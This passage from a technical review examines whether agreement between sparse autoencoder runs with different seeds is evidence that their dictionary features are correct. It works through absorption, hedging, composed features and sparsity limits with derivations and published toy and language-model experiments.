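Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, is more optimistic about real K-means, which starts from random centres and can stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. With three centres, two well-separated clusters and a suitable method for choosing the starting centres, the algorithm splits one cluster in about half of the runs and the other cluster in the rest. This instability correctly indicates that $K$ is too large. She expects real K-means to be stable at the correct $K$ and unstable above it, but it can be stable or unstable when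 $K$ is too small.

In her example of a $K$ that is too small, K-means fits two centres to three clusters, which lie around $(-5,-7)$, $(-5,7)$ and $(5,7)$. With equal numbers of points in each cluster, it nearly always merged the top two. When the top right cluster held 60% of the points, it sometimes merged the two on the left instead. The objective still has one best solution in this case, since its value is 15.0 with the top pair merged and 19.6 with the left pair merged. The runs disagreed because some stopped at a local minimum.

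### From clusters to dictionary size

Dictionary size $M$ corresponds to $K$, and a dictionary that is too small can be stable for the same reason. In the earlier example of one unit and two nearly independent features, the loss had one best solution, close to the more frequent feature. If the two features are instead equally frequent and never occur together, learning either one gives the same loss, and two runs that each learn one at random agree half the time.

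The same holds for the 256-element dictionaries that Huben discussed. The team's 512 features had different frequencies, so all runs could learn the 256 most common ones. With equal frequencies, each run might learn a different random half. Two such dictionaries would share about half of their elements, and with the chance level of 0.18 their MMCS would be about 0.59 instead of 1. The agreement criterion would not detect this difference, because a larger, complete dictionary contains every possible half, so the score would be 1 in both cases. Comparing dictionaries of the same size would sometimes reveal that they are too small, but the original rule does not use this evidence.

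The synthetic experiment of Nelson and colleagues has rival dictionaries of this kind. They generated data from 4,096 directions with strengths that were equally often positive and negative. TopK units in their setup have only positive activations, so the SAE would need 8,192 units to cover each direction and its opposite, but it had 4,096. Any half of the 8,192 would fit the data about equally well. If each run learned a random half, about 62% of the elements would have a match under the method they used, which pairs elements one-to-one and ignores sign. The measured average cosine was 0.61, and allowing negative activations raised it to 0.94. One dictionary generated the data in both cases, but with only positive activations, the loss probably had a vast number of nearly equal minima.

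In K-means, an extra centre always lowers the error by splitting a cluster, but when an SAE dictionary is too large, a surplus unit can die. A dead unit's direction doesn't affect the loss, so the best dictionary is no longer unique and agreement falls, as predicted in the 2022 argument. Surplus units can also stay active and represent frequent combinations of features. Two perpendicular features at strength 1 add 2 to the L1 penalty when represented separately, but only 1.41 when a single unit represents the pair. If one pair is much more frequent than the others, every run lowers its loss most by adding the same unit for that pair.

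The theorems about clustering do not apply directly to SAEs because they assume that the algorithm finds the global minimum and that the sample grows without limit. SAE training uses a finite sample and may end in a local minimum, so low agreement does not imply that the loss has several best dictionaries. Clustering studies also usually draw a new sample for each run, whereas SAE runs often use the same data and differ only in their starting weights.

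Von Luxburg's more favourable conclusions about K-means as run in practice apply to perhaps ten clusters. She warns that with a hundred clusters, the method for spreading out the starting centres is likely to fail, and SAEs have thousands of elements. The loss may also determine only some elements of a dictionary. In a clustering of three groups, merging a different pair changes much of the result, but two SAEs can agree on every common feature and still disagree about most of the rare ones.

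## Do wrong dictionaries differ from run to run?

Agreement is evidence of correctness only if runs that go wrong differ from one another. The parent-and-child example showed that the L1 penalty can favour one particular false dictionary. A short proof shows that when all strengths are fixed at 1, every run that minimises the loss must learn that false dictionary, and a larger dictionary does not help.

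### A false dictionary that is the only best one

When the parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$ always have strength 1, every non-zero activation vector is either $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. The true dictionary reconstructs these two inputs with activations that sum to 1 and 2. The false dictionary $\{f_1, g\}$, with $g = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, also reconstructs both exactly, but its activations sum to 1 and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

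No dictionary can do better. Take any reconstruction $\hat{x} = \sum_j c_j d_j$ with non-negative activations $c_j$ and elements $d_j$ of length 1. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert \hat{x} \rVert \le \sum_j c_j,$$

with equality only if all the active elements point the same way. The loss on an input $x$ is therefore at least $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \hat{x} \rVert$. This is smallest when $\hat{x}$ points along $x$ and is shorter than $x$ by $\alpha/2$, so

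$$L(x) \ge \alpha \lVert x \rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{4} \qquad \text{for } \alpha < 2\lVert x \rVert.$$

To reach this bound on both inputs, a dictionary needs an element along $f_1$ and another along $f_1 + f_2$. Only the pair $\{f_1, g\}$ has both, so it is the unique best pair for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. An SAE can also compute the activations, with one unit responding to $f_1 - f_2$ and another to $f_2$.

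Every run that reaches the optimum learns these two directions, so the MMCS between runs is 1. The MMCS of the true features against the dictionary is only $(1 + 0.707)/2 = 0.854$, because the nearest element to $f_2$ is 45 degrees away.

The bound does not depend on dictionary size. In an optimal dictionary with more than two elements, every extra element is either dead or a copy of $f_1$ or $g$, so both elements of the two-element dictionary have perfect matches in every larger one. A dictionary with a single element matches slightly less well. If the parent occurs alone three times as often as with the child, and the penalty is weak, the single element's best direction lies about 17 degrees from $f_1$, and it scores 0.96 against the larger dictionaries.

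The signals from 2022 would therefore all indicate a dictionary of two elements. Agreement is highest at two, and units begin to die above that size. There are two true features, but one of the dictionary's two elements is false.

Replacing the penalty with a TopK rule does not necessarily help. If only one unit may be active per input, $\{f_1, g\}$ is again the only pair with zero error.

### Absorption

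Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this error in trained SAEs and named it feature absorption, because the child's element absorbs the parent's direction. They generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four units. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features (the child) occurred only with the common one (the parent), the child's element pointed along the sum of the two, and the parent's unit switched off whenever the child was active. The SAE still learned the two features that remained independent correctly.

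They also proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily along a path from the true dictionary to the absorbed one, with exact reconstruction throughout. Their proof lets the child's column grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the gain. If one keeps it at length 1 and adds a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction before rescaling, the activations on $f_1 + f_2$ sum to

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

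which still falls all the way from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. No barrier separates the true dictionary from the false one, so a run could start at the true features and slide away from them.

The error is smaller under less rigid conditions. When the parent's strength varied a little, the child's unit had an activation of 1.27 on an input that contained both features at strength 1. Since the columns have length 1, this implies that the learned element was about 38 degrees from the true child. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances, the activation was 1.05, which implies an angle of about 18 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.95, so the element would count as a match at a cutoff of 0.9 even in a comparison with the true features.

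Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. An average of 2.14 of their twelve features were active, but they allowed the SAE an average of only two active units. Absorption lets one unit represent parent and child together, which reduces the average number of units needed from 2.14 to 1.90. Without this or a similar reduction, the SAE would have exceeded its limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether absorption would also occur with a higher limit.

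None of these toy experiments compared seeds, so we can only infer from the loss that absorption recurs from run to run. The inference is strong if the parent feature is always active when the child is.

In language models the evidence is more mixed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, across several models, sizes and designs. In one SAE, the unit for words that start with S did not respond to "short", and the unit for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. But which letters were affected varied widely between SAEs. Those SAEs differed in layer, size or sparsity, so we can't tell how much two SAEs would differ if only their seeds differed.

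### Features that come in pairs

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) looked at features that occur in combination, such as a shape and a colour. Each input contained one of two features $x_1, x_2$ and one of two features $y_1, y_2$, with all four combinations equally frequent. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions. It placed $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors, five times at each setting.

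When the strengths of the two active features were independent, the SAEs almost always learned the four diagonals, each halfway between an $x$ and a $y$. Each true feature then has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest dictionary element. Four random directions in a plane would average 0.72, so by this measure the SAEs did no better than chance. Yet two runs that both learn the diagonals agree perfectly with each other. Anders and colleagues show the five runs side by side, so the repetition is visible, but do not compute an agreement score.

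The L1 penalty explains the result. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the activations sum to 1 on average with the true features, but only 0.94 with the diagonals.

Readers disputed whether the diagonals were wrong. In another version of the data, the two active features always had equal strength, so every input lay on a diagonal. Four diagonal features, active one at a time, would have generated the same data, so no method could tell which set was true. Evan Anders agreed with this criticism. One reader argued more generally that the training data contained no information about the original axes. This is untrue when the strengths are independent, because the inputs then fill a square whose sides are parallel to those axes. The data in that case distinguish the true features from the diagonals, but the penalty still favours the diagonals.

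In the version with equal strengths, the bound from the triangle inequality makes the diagonals the unique best dictionary. But Demian Till, who had earlier predicted that SAEs would learn composed features, pointed out that very few runs came close to it. The wrong dictionaries differed between runs because training got stuck before it reached the diagonals, which are also wrong. Better optimisation would have made the runs agree more without recovering the original features.

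Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. SAEs found the true features more often, though not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty coefficient showed a robust trend. Here the average sum of activations is 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty is now lower for the true features. Runs that still learned the diagonals had failed to find the better solution. The diagonals have the lower penalty only if more than about 78% of inputs contain a pair.

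### Why the larger toy models did better

Logan Riggs replied to Anders and colleagues that the Conjecture team had run a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions and found settings that recovered the true features. This is a fair objection to any claim that SAEs generally learn combinations. The frequencies in the Conjecture data explain why the two experiments gave different results.

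With about five of 512 features active, a typical feature is active in 1% of inputs, and two nearly independent features occur together in about one input in 10,000. Suppose an SAE replaced $f_2$ with the diagonal $g$, and the strengths were 1. This would lower the loss by 0.59 times the penalty's weight on each input with both features, but add 0.5 to the squared error on each input with $f_2$ alone. With a weight of 0.05, from the middle of the good range, the increase averaged over all inputs is more than a thousand times the reduction, so the true dictionary has the lower loss.

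Anders and colleagues also expected recovery to improve with more features in each set. Two sets of $n$ features contain $2n$ features in total, but there are $n^2$ ways to pair a feature from one set with a feature from the other. The two numbers are equal only at $n = 2$, which is the case Anders and colleagues tested. With ten features in each set, a dictionary of 20 elements could hold only a fifth of the 100 pairs.

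But making a toy model larger doesn't prevent errors on a child feature that always occurs with its parent. In the experiment with four features, the SAE learned the two independent features perfectly but learned the child wrongly. Adding 500 more independent features presumably wouldn't change the incentive for absorption. The good results in large toy models show that nearly independent features cause few systematic errors, but they don't show how common strong dependence is in a language model.

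### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption can occur in a dictionary with enough elements for every feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied dictionaries with too few. They trained an SAE with a single element on two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. The parent was active in 25% of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. The learned element was mostly the parent, but it had a component along the child about a quarter as large.

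The earlier formula for one unit and two features predicts nearly the same mixture. Let $p_{10}$ be the frequency of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ that of both together. With strengths of 1 and no decoder bias, the formula for the angle $\theta$ between the element and the parent becomes

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

Here $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, which gives an angle of 13 degrees and a ratio of 0.24 between the two components. Chanin and colleagues call this mixture "feature hedging" because the element partly covers both features instead of representing one fully.

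A plot of the loss for every direction between parent and child shows a single minimum, which lies between the two. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0 to 0.1 did not move it. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and a stronger penalty can't remove it here because a small component along the child doesn't make the unit active more often. When the features were merely correlated, so that the second could also occur alone, a coefficient of 0.1 prevented hedging but 0.001 did not. When the features tended to avoid each other, the unit acquired a negative component along the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not remove it.

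The single minimum implies that different seeds should reach the same mixture. Chanin and colleagues did not compare runs on the toy data to test this.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes should expose hedging better than it exposes absorption. With two units instead of one, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the correlated and anticorrelated cases. But the comparison isn't very sensitive, because an element 13 degrees from the parent has a cosine of 0.97 with it and would count as an excellent match in a larger dictionary that contains the exact parent.

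Two dictionaries can agree even when they make different errors. If the parent occurs with the child three times as often as alone, the narrow dictionary's hedged element lies 40 degrees from the parent. A dictionary with two elements and an L1 penalty would learn the parent and the absorbed child $g$, which lies 45 degrees from the parent. The cosine between the hedged element and $g$ is above 0.99, although neither represents a true feature.

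For language models, Chanin and colleagues devised an indirect test. They added 64 units to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old elements moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old element had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new unit represents the feature. In one case, a new unit responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the old element that lost most of this direction represented the more general HTML attribute "rel".

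This movement shrank as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 elements but never reached zero. Comparing two large dictionaries may therefore miss hedging too, because if both lack the same feature, both can carry traces of it in the same elements.

### Too few active units

An SAE with a large enough dictionary can still mix features if too few units may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features, of which two are active on average. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active units recovered all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a second SAE at the true features but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active units. Training moved it away from the true features, and the elements for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations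 were negative, the components were also negative.

In a larger model, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, they limited the SAE to five active units. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Training to reduce this error would therefore strongly favor moving away from the true features, even if the SAE had found them.

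They also proved that, for a simplified TopK SAE, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum if some inputs have more than $K$ active features. Suppose unit $i$ is active, and feature $j$ is present but no active unit represents it. Tilting dictionary element $i$ towards $f_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ recovers some of the missing feature, which lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of $i$ and $j$. On other inputs the tilt raises the error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the error overall.

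The proof predicts positive components whenever features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In the five-feature model, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the decoder bias, a constant vector that many SAEs add to every reconstruction. The bias can supply the average amount of whatever the active units omit, so the elements need to account only for departures from this average, whose sign depends on the correlation. In *Feature Hedging*, the bias did this when the features were independent. It pointed along the feature that had no unit, and its length was 0.2, the frequency of that feature.

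Too few active units are probably worse for the agreement criterion than too many. When the limit on active units is too low, the loss pushes every run away from the truth in a direction that the correlations determine, so agreement may stay high. When the limit is too high, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data about equally well, so runs have more freedom to differ and agreement should drop. This is a prediction from the loss. *Sparse but Wrong* uses five seeds for some of its toy experiments, but it measures how similar the elements of one dictionary are to each other, not how well the seeds agree.

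If the paper's conclusions carry over to language models, the harmful case, too few active units, is the usual one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that 200 to 250 units should be active for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and they found that most published SAEs use fewer than 100. They base the estimate on how similar the units within a dictionary are to each other and on how well sets of 16 units classify known concepts. They warn that the similarity measure has a broad minimum in some cases, so it rules out very low values more reliably than it identifies the right one.

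Even when wrong dictionaries differ, they may not differ by much. Suppose inputs contain $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ alone or both, in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1, and only one unit may be active. One best solution recovers $f_1$ exactly and tilts the other element 17 degrees from $f_2$ towards $f_1$. By symmetry, another recovers $f_2$ exactly and tilts the other element from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. Runs would split evenly between the two, so their errors would differ between runs, as the agreement criterion requires. But the MMCS between the two dictionaries is 0.96, so a cutoff of 0.9 would accept every element, including the tilted ones.

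### What the runs have in common

Runs with different seeds can produce the same wrong result only because of something they share. The errors above and those from earlier experiments suggest five sources of shared bias.

| Source | How it can produce a shared error | What a new seed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An L1 penalty favours absorption, and a low limit on active units favours mixtures | Nothing |
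| Architecture | A dictionary with too few elements hedges | Nothing |
| Initialisation | Runs that start close together may settle in the same poor solution | The random draw, but not the recipe |
| Training procedure | A rule or schedule steers all runs towards similar elements | Random choices within the procedure, such as batch order |
| Training data | Features that always occur together look like one feature | At most the sample or its order |

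The boundary between objective and architecture is partly a matter of convention. A TopK SAE produces sparsity through a limit on active units that is built into the network, while an L1 SAE uses a penalty in the training objective for the same purpose. Both the limit and the penalty stay the same when only the seed changes.

Initialisation is the source that a seed varies most directly, but a seed doesn't vary every part of it. In the language-model SAEs in *Feature Hedging*, for example, each unit's encoder and decoder directions start out identical, with length 0.1. A new seed draws new directions, but the two still match and have the same length. The experiment that started an SAE at the true features clearly shows which way the loss pushes, but it can't show whether runs from random starting points would all end in the same place.

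The training procedure can cause errors that runs share, as in the resampling spike, where agreement rose because runs replaced dead units in the same way. A training schedule can also cause lasting errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on their 50-feature data while gradually moving the number of active units to the correct value of 11. When they started from 20, the SAE learned the true features. When they started from two, many elements were still wrong at the end. Every seed with that schedule goes through the same harmful phase, but the experiment did not test whether they all keep the same wrong elements. Different seeds might keep different ones.

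Common training data is the hardest source of agreement to classify, because it is also the legitimate one. True features should recur because every run trains on data that those features generated. But the data also contain the correlations that make false elements useful. Drawing a fresh sample does not remove these correlations, since a child feature that always occurs with its parent does so in every sample. Many comparisons of SAEs reuse the same sample.

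Most of the errors require both a dependency in the data and an objective or architecture that handles it badly. In the absorption experiment, the L1 penalty did no harm when the four features were independent, and the dependency between parent and child would have caused no errors under an objective that favoured the true dictionary. A type of SAE therefore has no fixed rate of systematic errors, because the rate depends on how often the data contain dependencies that it handles badly.

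In the formula for the value of a match, errors that depend on the seed can recur only by accident, at the rate $r$, while errors from any other cause count toward the systematic share $b$. In the four-feature experiment, which is an extreme case, three of the four elements are true and the only false one is the absorbed child. If every run reaches the same solution, all false elements are systematic and $b = 1$. An element picked at random then has a 75% chance of being true before any comparison, and finding it in a thousand runs doesn't change that probability.

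## Experiments that measure agreement and recovery together

Measuring how often false elements recur requires data with known true features and several runs to compare. The 2022 toy experiments had both, but at good settings their SAEs learned hardly any false elements. A few later studies give figures for SAEs that partly failed, and one of them compares agreement and recovery element by element.

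### Agreement as a stand-in for recovery

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree. Their score is the mean absolute cosine after one-to-one matching, and it allows sets of different sizes. The score measures agreement when it compares two runs, and recovery when it compares a run with the true features. If the dictionary is too small, some true features have no match, and the recovery score leaves them out.

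Song and colleagues first tested SAEs on 50,000 vectors built from 16 features, each a random direction in eight dimensions. Each vector combined three features, chosen at random, with independent Gaussian strengths. TopK SAEs with the correct size and sparsity scored about 0.97 on both agreement and recovery. SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.63 on recovery and had similar agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement can be used in place of recovery when the true features are unknown.

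The result for the L1 penalty supports this only weakly because it is close to chance. Two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions have an average absolute cosine of roughly 0.6 after one-to-one matching. For dictionaries of the correct size, the agreement and recovery scores must be the same at both extremes, because two dictionaries that match the true features also match each other, and two that are unrelated to the true features and to each other score at chance in every comparison.

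Intermediate scores provide the useful evidence. The agreement and recovery scores of the TopK SAEs followed the same trend during training. But unfinished runs with different starting weights probably make mostly unrelated errors, so this trend probably does little to resolve the doubt about the criterion, which comes from errors that runs share.

When the dictionary was too large, with 160 units for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Song and colleagues found that the SAE learned several good approximations of the same true feature, and different runs kept different ones. If one run has three copies of a feature and another has one, one-to-one matching lowers the agreement score. The MMCS of 2022 would not, because several elements can share a nearest neighbour.

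This result also limits what we can infer from low agreement. According to *Position*, low agreement suggests that an SAE is unlikely to converge to a well-defined set of true features. A researcher who relied on this claim might reject the larger dictionary, although it contained nearly all the true features and only needed its duplicates removed.

Song and colleagues also describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. This holds if the errors of different runs are unrelated, because the cosine between two runs is then the product of their cosines to the true direction. If the errors are identical, the cosine between the runs is 1. In the parent-and-child example, agreement was 1 and recovery was 0.854, so agreement was not a lower bound.

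### Agreement that rose while recovery did not

When the dictionary had only 80 units for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. *Position* interprets the joint decline as a sign that both scores respond to a lack of capacity. A related experiment used the same sizes but varied how the features occurred together. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into equal clusters, and each input contained eight features from a single cluster.

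| Clusters | Features per cluster | Agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.621 | 0.742 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.634 | 0.747 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.665 | 0.746 |

The vectors in this experiment had only 20 dimensions, so 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 true features and a little over 0.5 against each other. Every value in the table is therefore only moderately above chance, and a recovery of 0.74 does not mean that the SAEs found three quarters of the true features.

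The row with 100 clusters is the most informative. Each cluster has eight features, and each input contains eight features from one cluster, so all the features of a cluster are always active together. If their strengths are independent Gaussians, as in the other data, the inputs from one cluster form a Gaussian cloud in an eight-dimensional subspace. Let the columns of $A$ be the eight true features and $g$ the vector of their strengths. For any rotation $R$,

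$$Ag = (AR)(R^{\top} g),$$

and $R^{\top} g$ is again a vector of independent Gaussians. The columns of $AR$ could therefore have produced exactly the same data. No method could recover the individual features from these inputs, however many it had. Yet the recovery score was the same as with one cluster, and agreement was at its highest.

The shape of the clouds may explain the rise in agreement. A cloud is longer in some directions than in others, and an SAE with too few units reduces its error most by covering the long directions. Those directions are the same for every run, but they are generally not true features. The effect is small (0.044 over the whole table, with three seeds), so it suggests shared bias but is not strong evidence of it.

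Apart from the clusters, the data in *Position* gave the SAEs little opportunity for systematic errors. Features within a cluster occurred symmetrically, with no parent that was active whenever its child was, so there was no absorption to detect. Agreement closely matched recovery at the correct dictionary size, but the agreement criterion ought to work on data like this, where nearly all false elements should be accidental.

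In one experiment with ten clusters of 80 features, cluster frequencies fell in proportion to one over rank, and recovery was better for the more common clusters. The number of dictionary elements assigned to a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, which would give the most common cluster about 36 of the dictionary's 80 elements and the rarest fewer than two. In a larger version with 400,000 features and 1,000 dictionary elements, the elements that were active most often also agreed best between runs.

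That larger version has the same ambiguity as the 100-cluster data. Its clusters contain eight features on average, and eight are active at a time. The link between frequency and agreement is therefore not evidence that the most reproducible elements were individual true features.

### Choosing the number of active units

Song and colleagues recommend using agreement to choose how many units a TopK SAE may activate, since reconstruction always improves with more active units. They write that having too few or too many lowers both agreement and recovery. In a test with 40 true features, eight active at a time, recovery was highest when the SAE also had eight active units. Recovery dropped sharply with fewer active units and more gradually with more.

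The peak could also be due to the vectors in this test having eight dimensions. Any eight linearly independent directions can reproduce any vector in eight dimensions exactly, if negative activations are allowed. So with eight active features, which was the true number, even a random dictionary could in principle fit perfectly. A test with more dimensions than active features would separate the two explanations.

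Even a clean result from this test would not show how agreement behaves when features are correlated, because the test's features were nearly independent. An SAE with too few active units mixes correlated features in directions determined by the correlations, so different runs may learn the same mixtures. The loss in this test did not push runs toward the same errors in this way.

For language models, *Position* reports an agreement of 0.80, against a chance level of about 0.15, for TopK SAEs with 16,384 elements trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. For each SAE design, Song and colleagues chose the settings that scored highest on this same measure across three runs, so 0.80 comes from settings selected for high agreement. The average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group of elements and 0.96 for the most frequent group.

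They also had a language model write explanations for matched elements and rate how similar the explanations were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 on average, and pairs below 0.11 scored 1.7. Pairs with high cosines therefore tend to behave similarly on text. But two copies of the same false element would also receive similar explanations, so the scores don't show whether the elements are true features.

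### False elements that recur

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) came closest to directly testing the criterion for single elements, in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. They followed the 2022 recipe, with 512 true features in 256 dimensions and exponentially decreasing frequencies, but made the task harder by activating 36 features at once. They also made features occur in groups. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 units and the correct number of active units on 100 million examples.

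For each dictionary element, Marks and colleagues computed the cosine with its match in a second run (agreement) and with its match among the true features (recovery). The correlation between the two was 0.625. Elements with higher agreement therefore tended to be closer to a true feature, but in a linear prediction, agreement accounts for only about 39% of the variation in recovery ($0.625^2 = 0.39$).

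The correlation was weakened by a cluster of elements that had close matches in the other SAE but poor matches among the true features, which makes them systematic errors. The cluster contained about 15 elements in some runs and about 5 in others, with nothing in between. Even 15 elements is only 3% of the dictionary, so a filter that accepted recurring elements would have accepted few of these errors.

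This is still not enough to calculate $b$, the share of false elements that are systematic, because that also requires the total number of false elements. If 150 elements were false, 15 systematic ones would make $b = 0.1$, and agreement could improve the odds that an element is true by up to a factor of ten. If only 20 were false, $b$ would be 0.75, and agreement could improve the odds by about a third at most.

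The elements in the cluster were active much less often than others. This resembles the earlier finding, on a language model, that rarely active units shared an encoder direction across seeds. Chance cannot explain the matches, since a random direction in 256 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.2 with its nearest neighbour among 512 others. Training must have moved these units in the same direction in both runs. Requiring a minimum activation frequency as well as agreement would remove many of them, but also rare true features.

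Marks and colleagues then used agreement to improve training. They restarted SAEs that had too many inactive units early in training, which raised the correlation from 0.625 to 0.668. They also trained several SAEs in parallel and added a penalty proportional to $1 - \mathrm{MMCS}$ between them. With both changes, the SAEs recovered more true features, and the cluster of recurring false elements disappeared.

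On this data, training dictionaries to agree also improved their recovery of the true features, or at least did not worsen it. The restarts may explain much of this result, since adding the penalty to SAEs with restarts changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%. Researchers who train SAEs to agree can no longer use the resulting agreement as evidence that the features are true, because the runs are not independent and agreement is part of their shared training objective.

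### A subspace that every run finds

A true feature may also fail to recur. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, with 16,384 elements each and only the starting weights differing. An element from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Roughly half of the elements reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. (Their tables give slightly different shares for this setting, 52% and 45% for the stable elements and 10% and 8% for the unstable ones.)

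As training rose from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable elements fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so undertraining does not explain all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable elements from the reconstructions raised the language model's prediction error far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones.

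SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed much better here than TopK SAEs. At a similar number of active units, 81% of the L1 SAEs' elements were stable and 0.3% were unstable, though these SAEs explained 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK. In *Position*, TopK SAEs agreed best, and the L1 design had many rarely active elements that lowered its score. If agreement measured correctness, the two studies would be evidence for opposite designs. They used different language models, layers and training, so the ranking of designs by agreement may depend on the setup.

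As a group, the unstable elements occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the full dimension compared with about 80%. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also accounted for much of the unstable group in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same subspace but divide it differently.

They built toy data to test whether this can happen. In 32 dimensions, they placed 80 true features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features at strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, and these recurred in nearly every run. Elements for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly.

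The uniqueness conditions discussed earlier suggest that the features in the plane will be hard to recover. With eight features active, the theorem requires any 16 true features to be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent. An input contains on average 1.6 of the 20 features in the plane. If it contains two, their sum is another vector in the same plane, which a single unit can represent as well as two can. Using one unit frees the other to represent something else, so the SAE gains little by keeping the features separate.

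However, differences in how each run divides the plane cannot fully explain the low match rate. At the matching cutoff of 0.7, two elements can be up to about 46 degrees apart. If each run had 20 elements pointing in random directions within the plane, an element would have a match in another run more than 99% of the time. A rate of 25% means that many elements lay partly outside the plane, or that few elements represented it. The subspaces from different runs were clearly more similar than expected by chance, but this does not show that the runs found the same plane.

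For these 20 features, agreement and recovery were both low. Low agreement correctly indicated that the learned elements were mostly false, but the data still contained information about the true features, because inputs with exactly one of the 20 features carry information about its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which one unstable unit was active, subtracted what the stable units explained and grouped the remainders. The centres of the groups matched the true features considerably better than the SAE's own elements did.

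This procedure used the known number of features in the plane, so it isn't yet a method for language models. It is also unclear how well the plane represents GPT-2, where the unstable elements spread over the equivalent of more than 450 of the 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues present the toy model as one possible cause of instability and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable element.

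### Low recovery without a comparison of runs

On toy data, three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered few or none of the 3,200 true features, even though dictionary size and sparsity were correct. They measured explained variance and recovery but not agreement between seeds, so it is unknown whether agreement would have revealed these failures to a researcher who did not know the true features. Measuring it in these cases would be a valuable test of the agreement criterion.

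When all features were equally frequent, agreement would probably have exposed the three failing designs and picked the right one, TopK. The features were independent and their directions random, so nothing in the data strongly favoured one wrong dictionary over another, and runs of the failing designs would have different errors. Two TopK runs, each with a recovery of 99.9%, would have to agree on nearly everything.

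The case with unequal frequencies is harder to predict. Activation probabilities ranged over a factor of about 20,000, and every run has the same frequent features to learn first. Suppose the recovered features recur exactly across runs and all other elements match only at the chance level, about 0.35 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. TopK, with 43% recovery, would then have an agreement of 0.63, and a design with 8% recovery would have 0.40, so agreement would rank them correctly. But if the elements that missed the true features converged on the same mixtures of frequent features in every run, a design with 8% recovery could have an agreement close to 1.

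Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B activations already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If two runs share starting weights and a direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point in each, their two versions of that direction will have a cosine of about $0.8^2 = 0.64$ even if their movements are unrelated. With separate starting weights, the same directions would match only at chance. Agreement between runs with a common initialisation may therefore be very weak evidence of what they learned.

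Their toy features were independent, and they acknowledge that features in real networks are correlated. So they also ran the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that combines superposition, correlation and hierarchy in large sets of known features. TopK again did best, with an MMCS between true and learned features of 0.64 at 20 active units and 0.83 at 100. The other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

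On this benchmark, ranking the eight combinations of design and sparsity by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, except that one pair was reversed. Explained variance needs only one run, so agreement would justify its extra runs only if it predicted recovery where explained variance does not.

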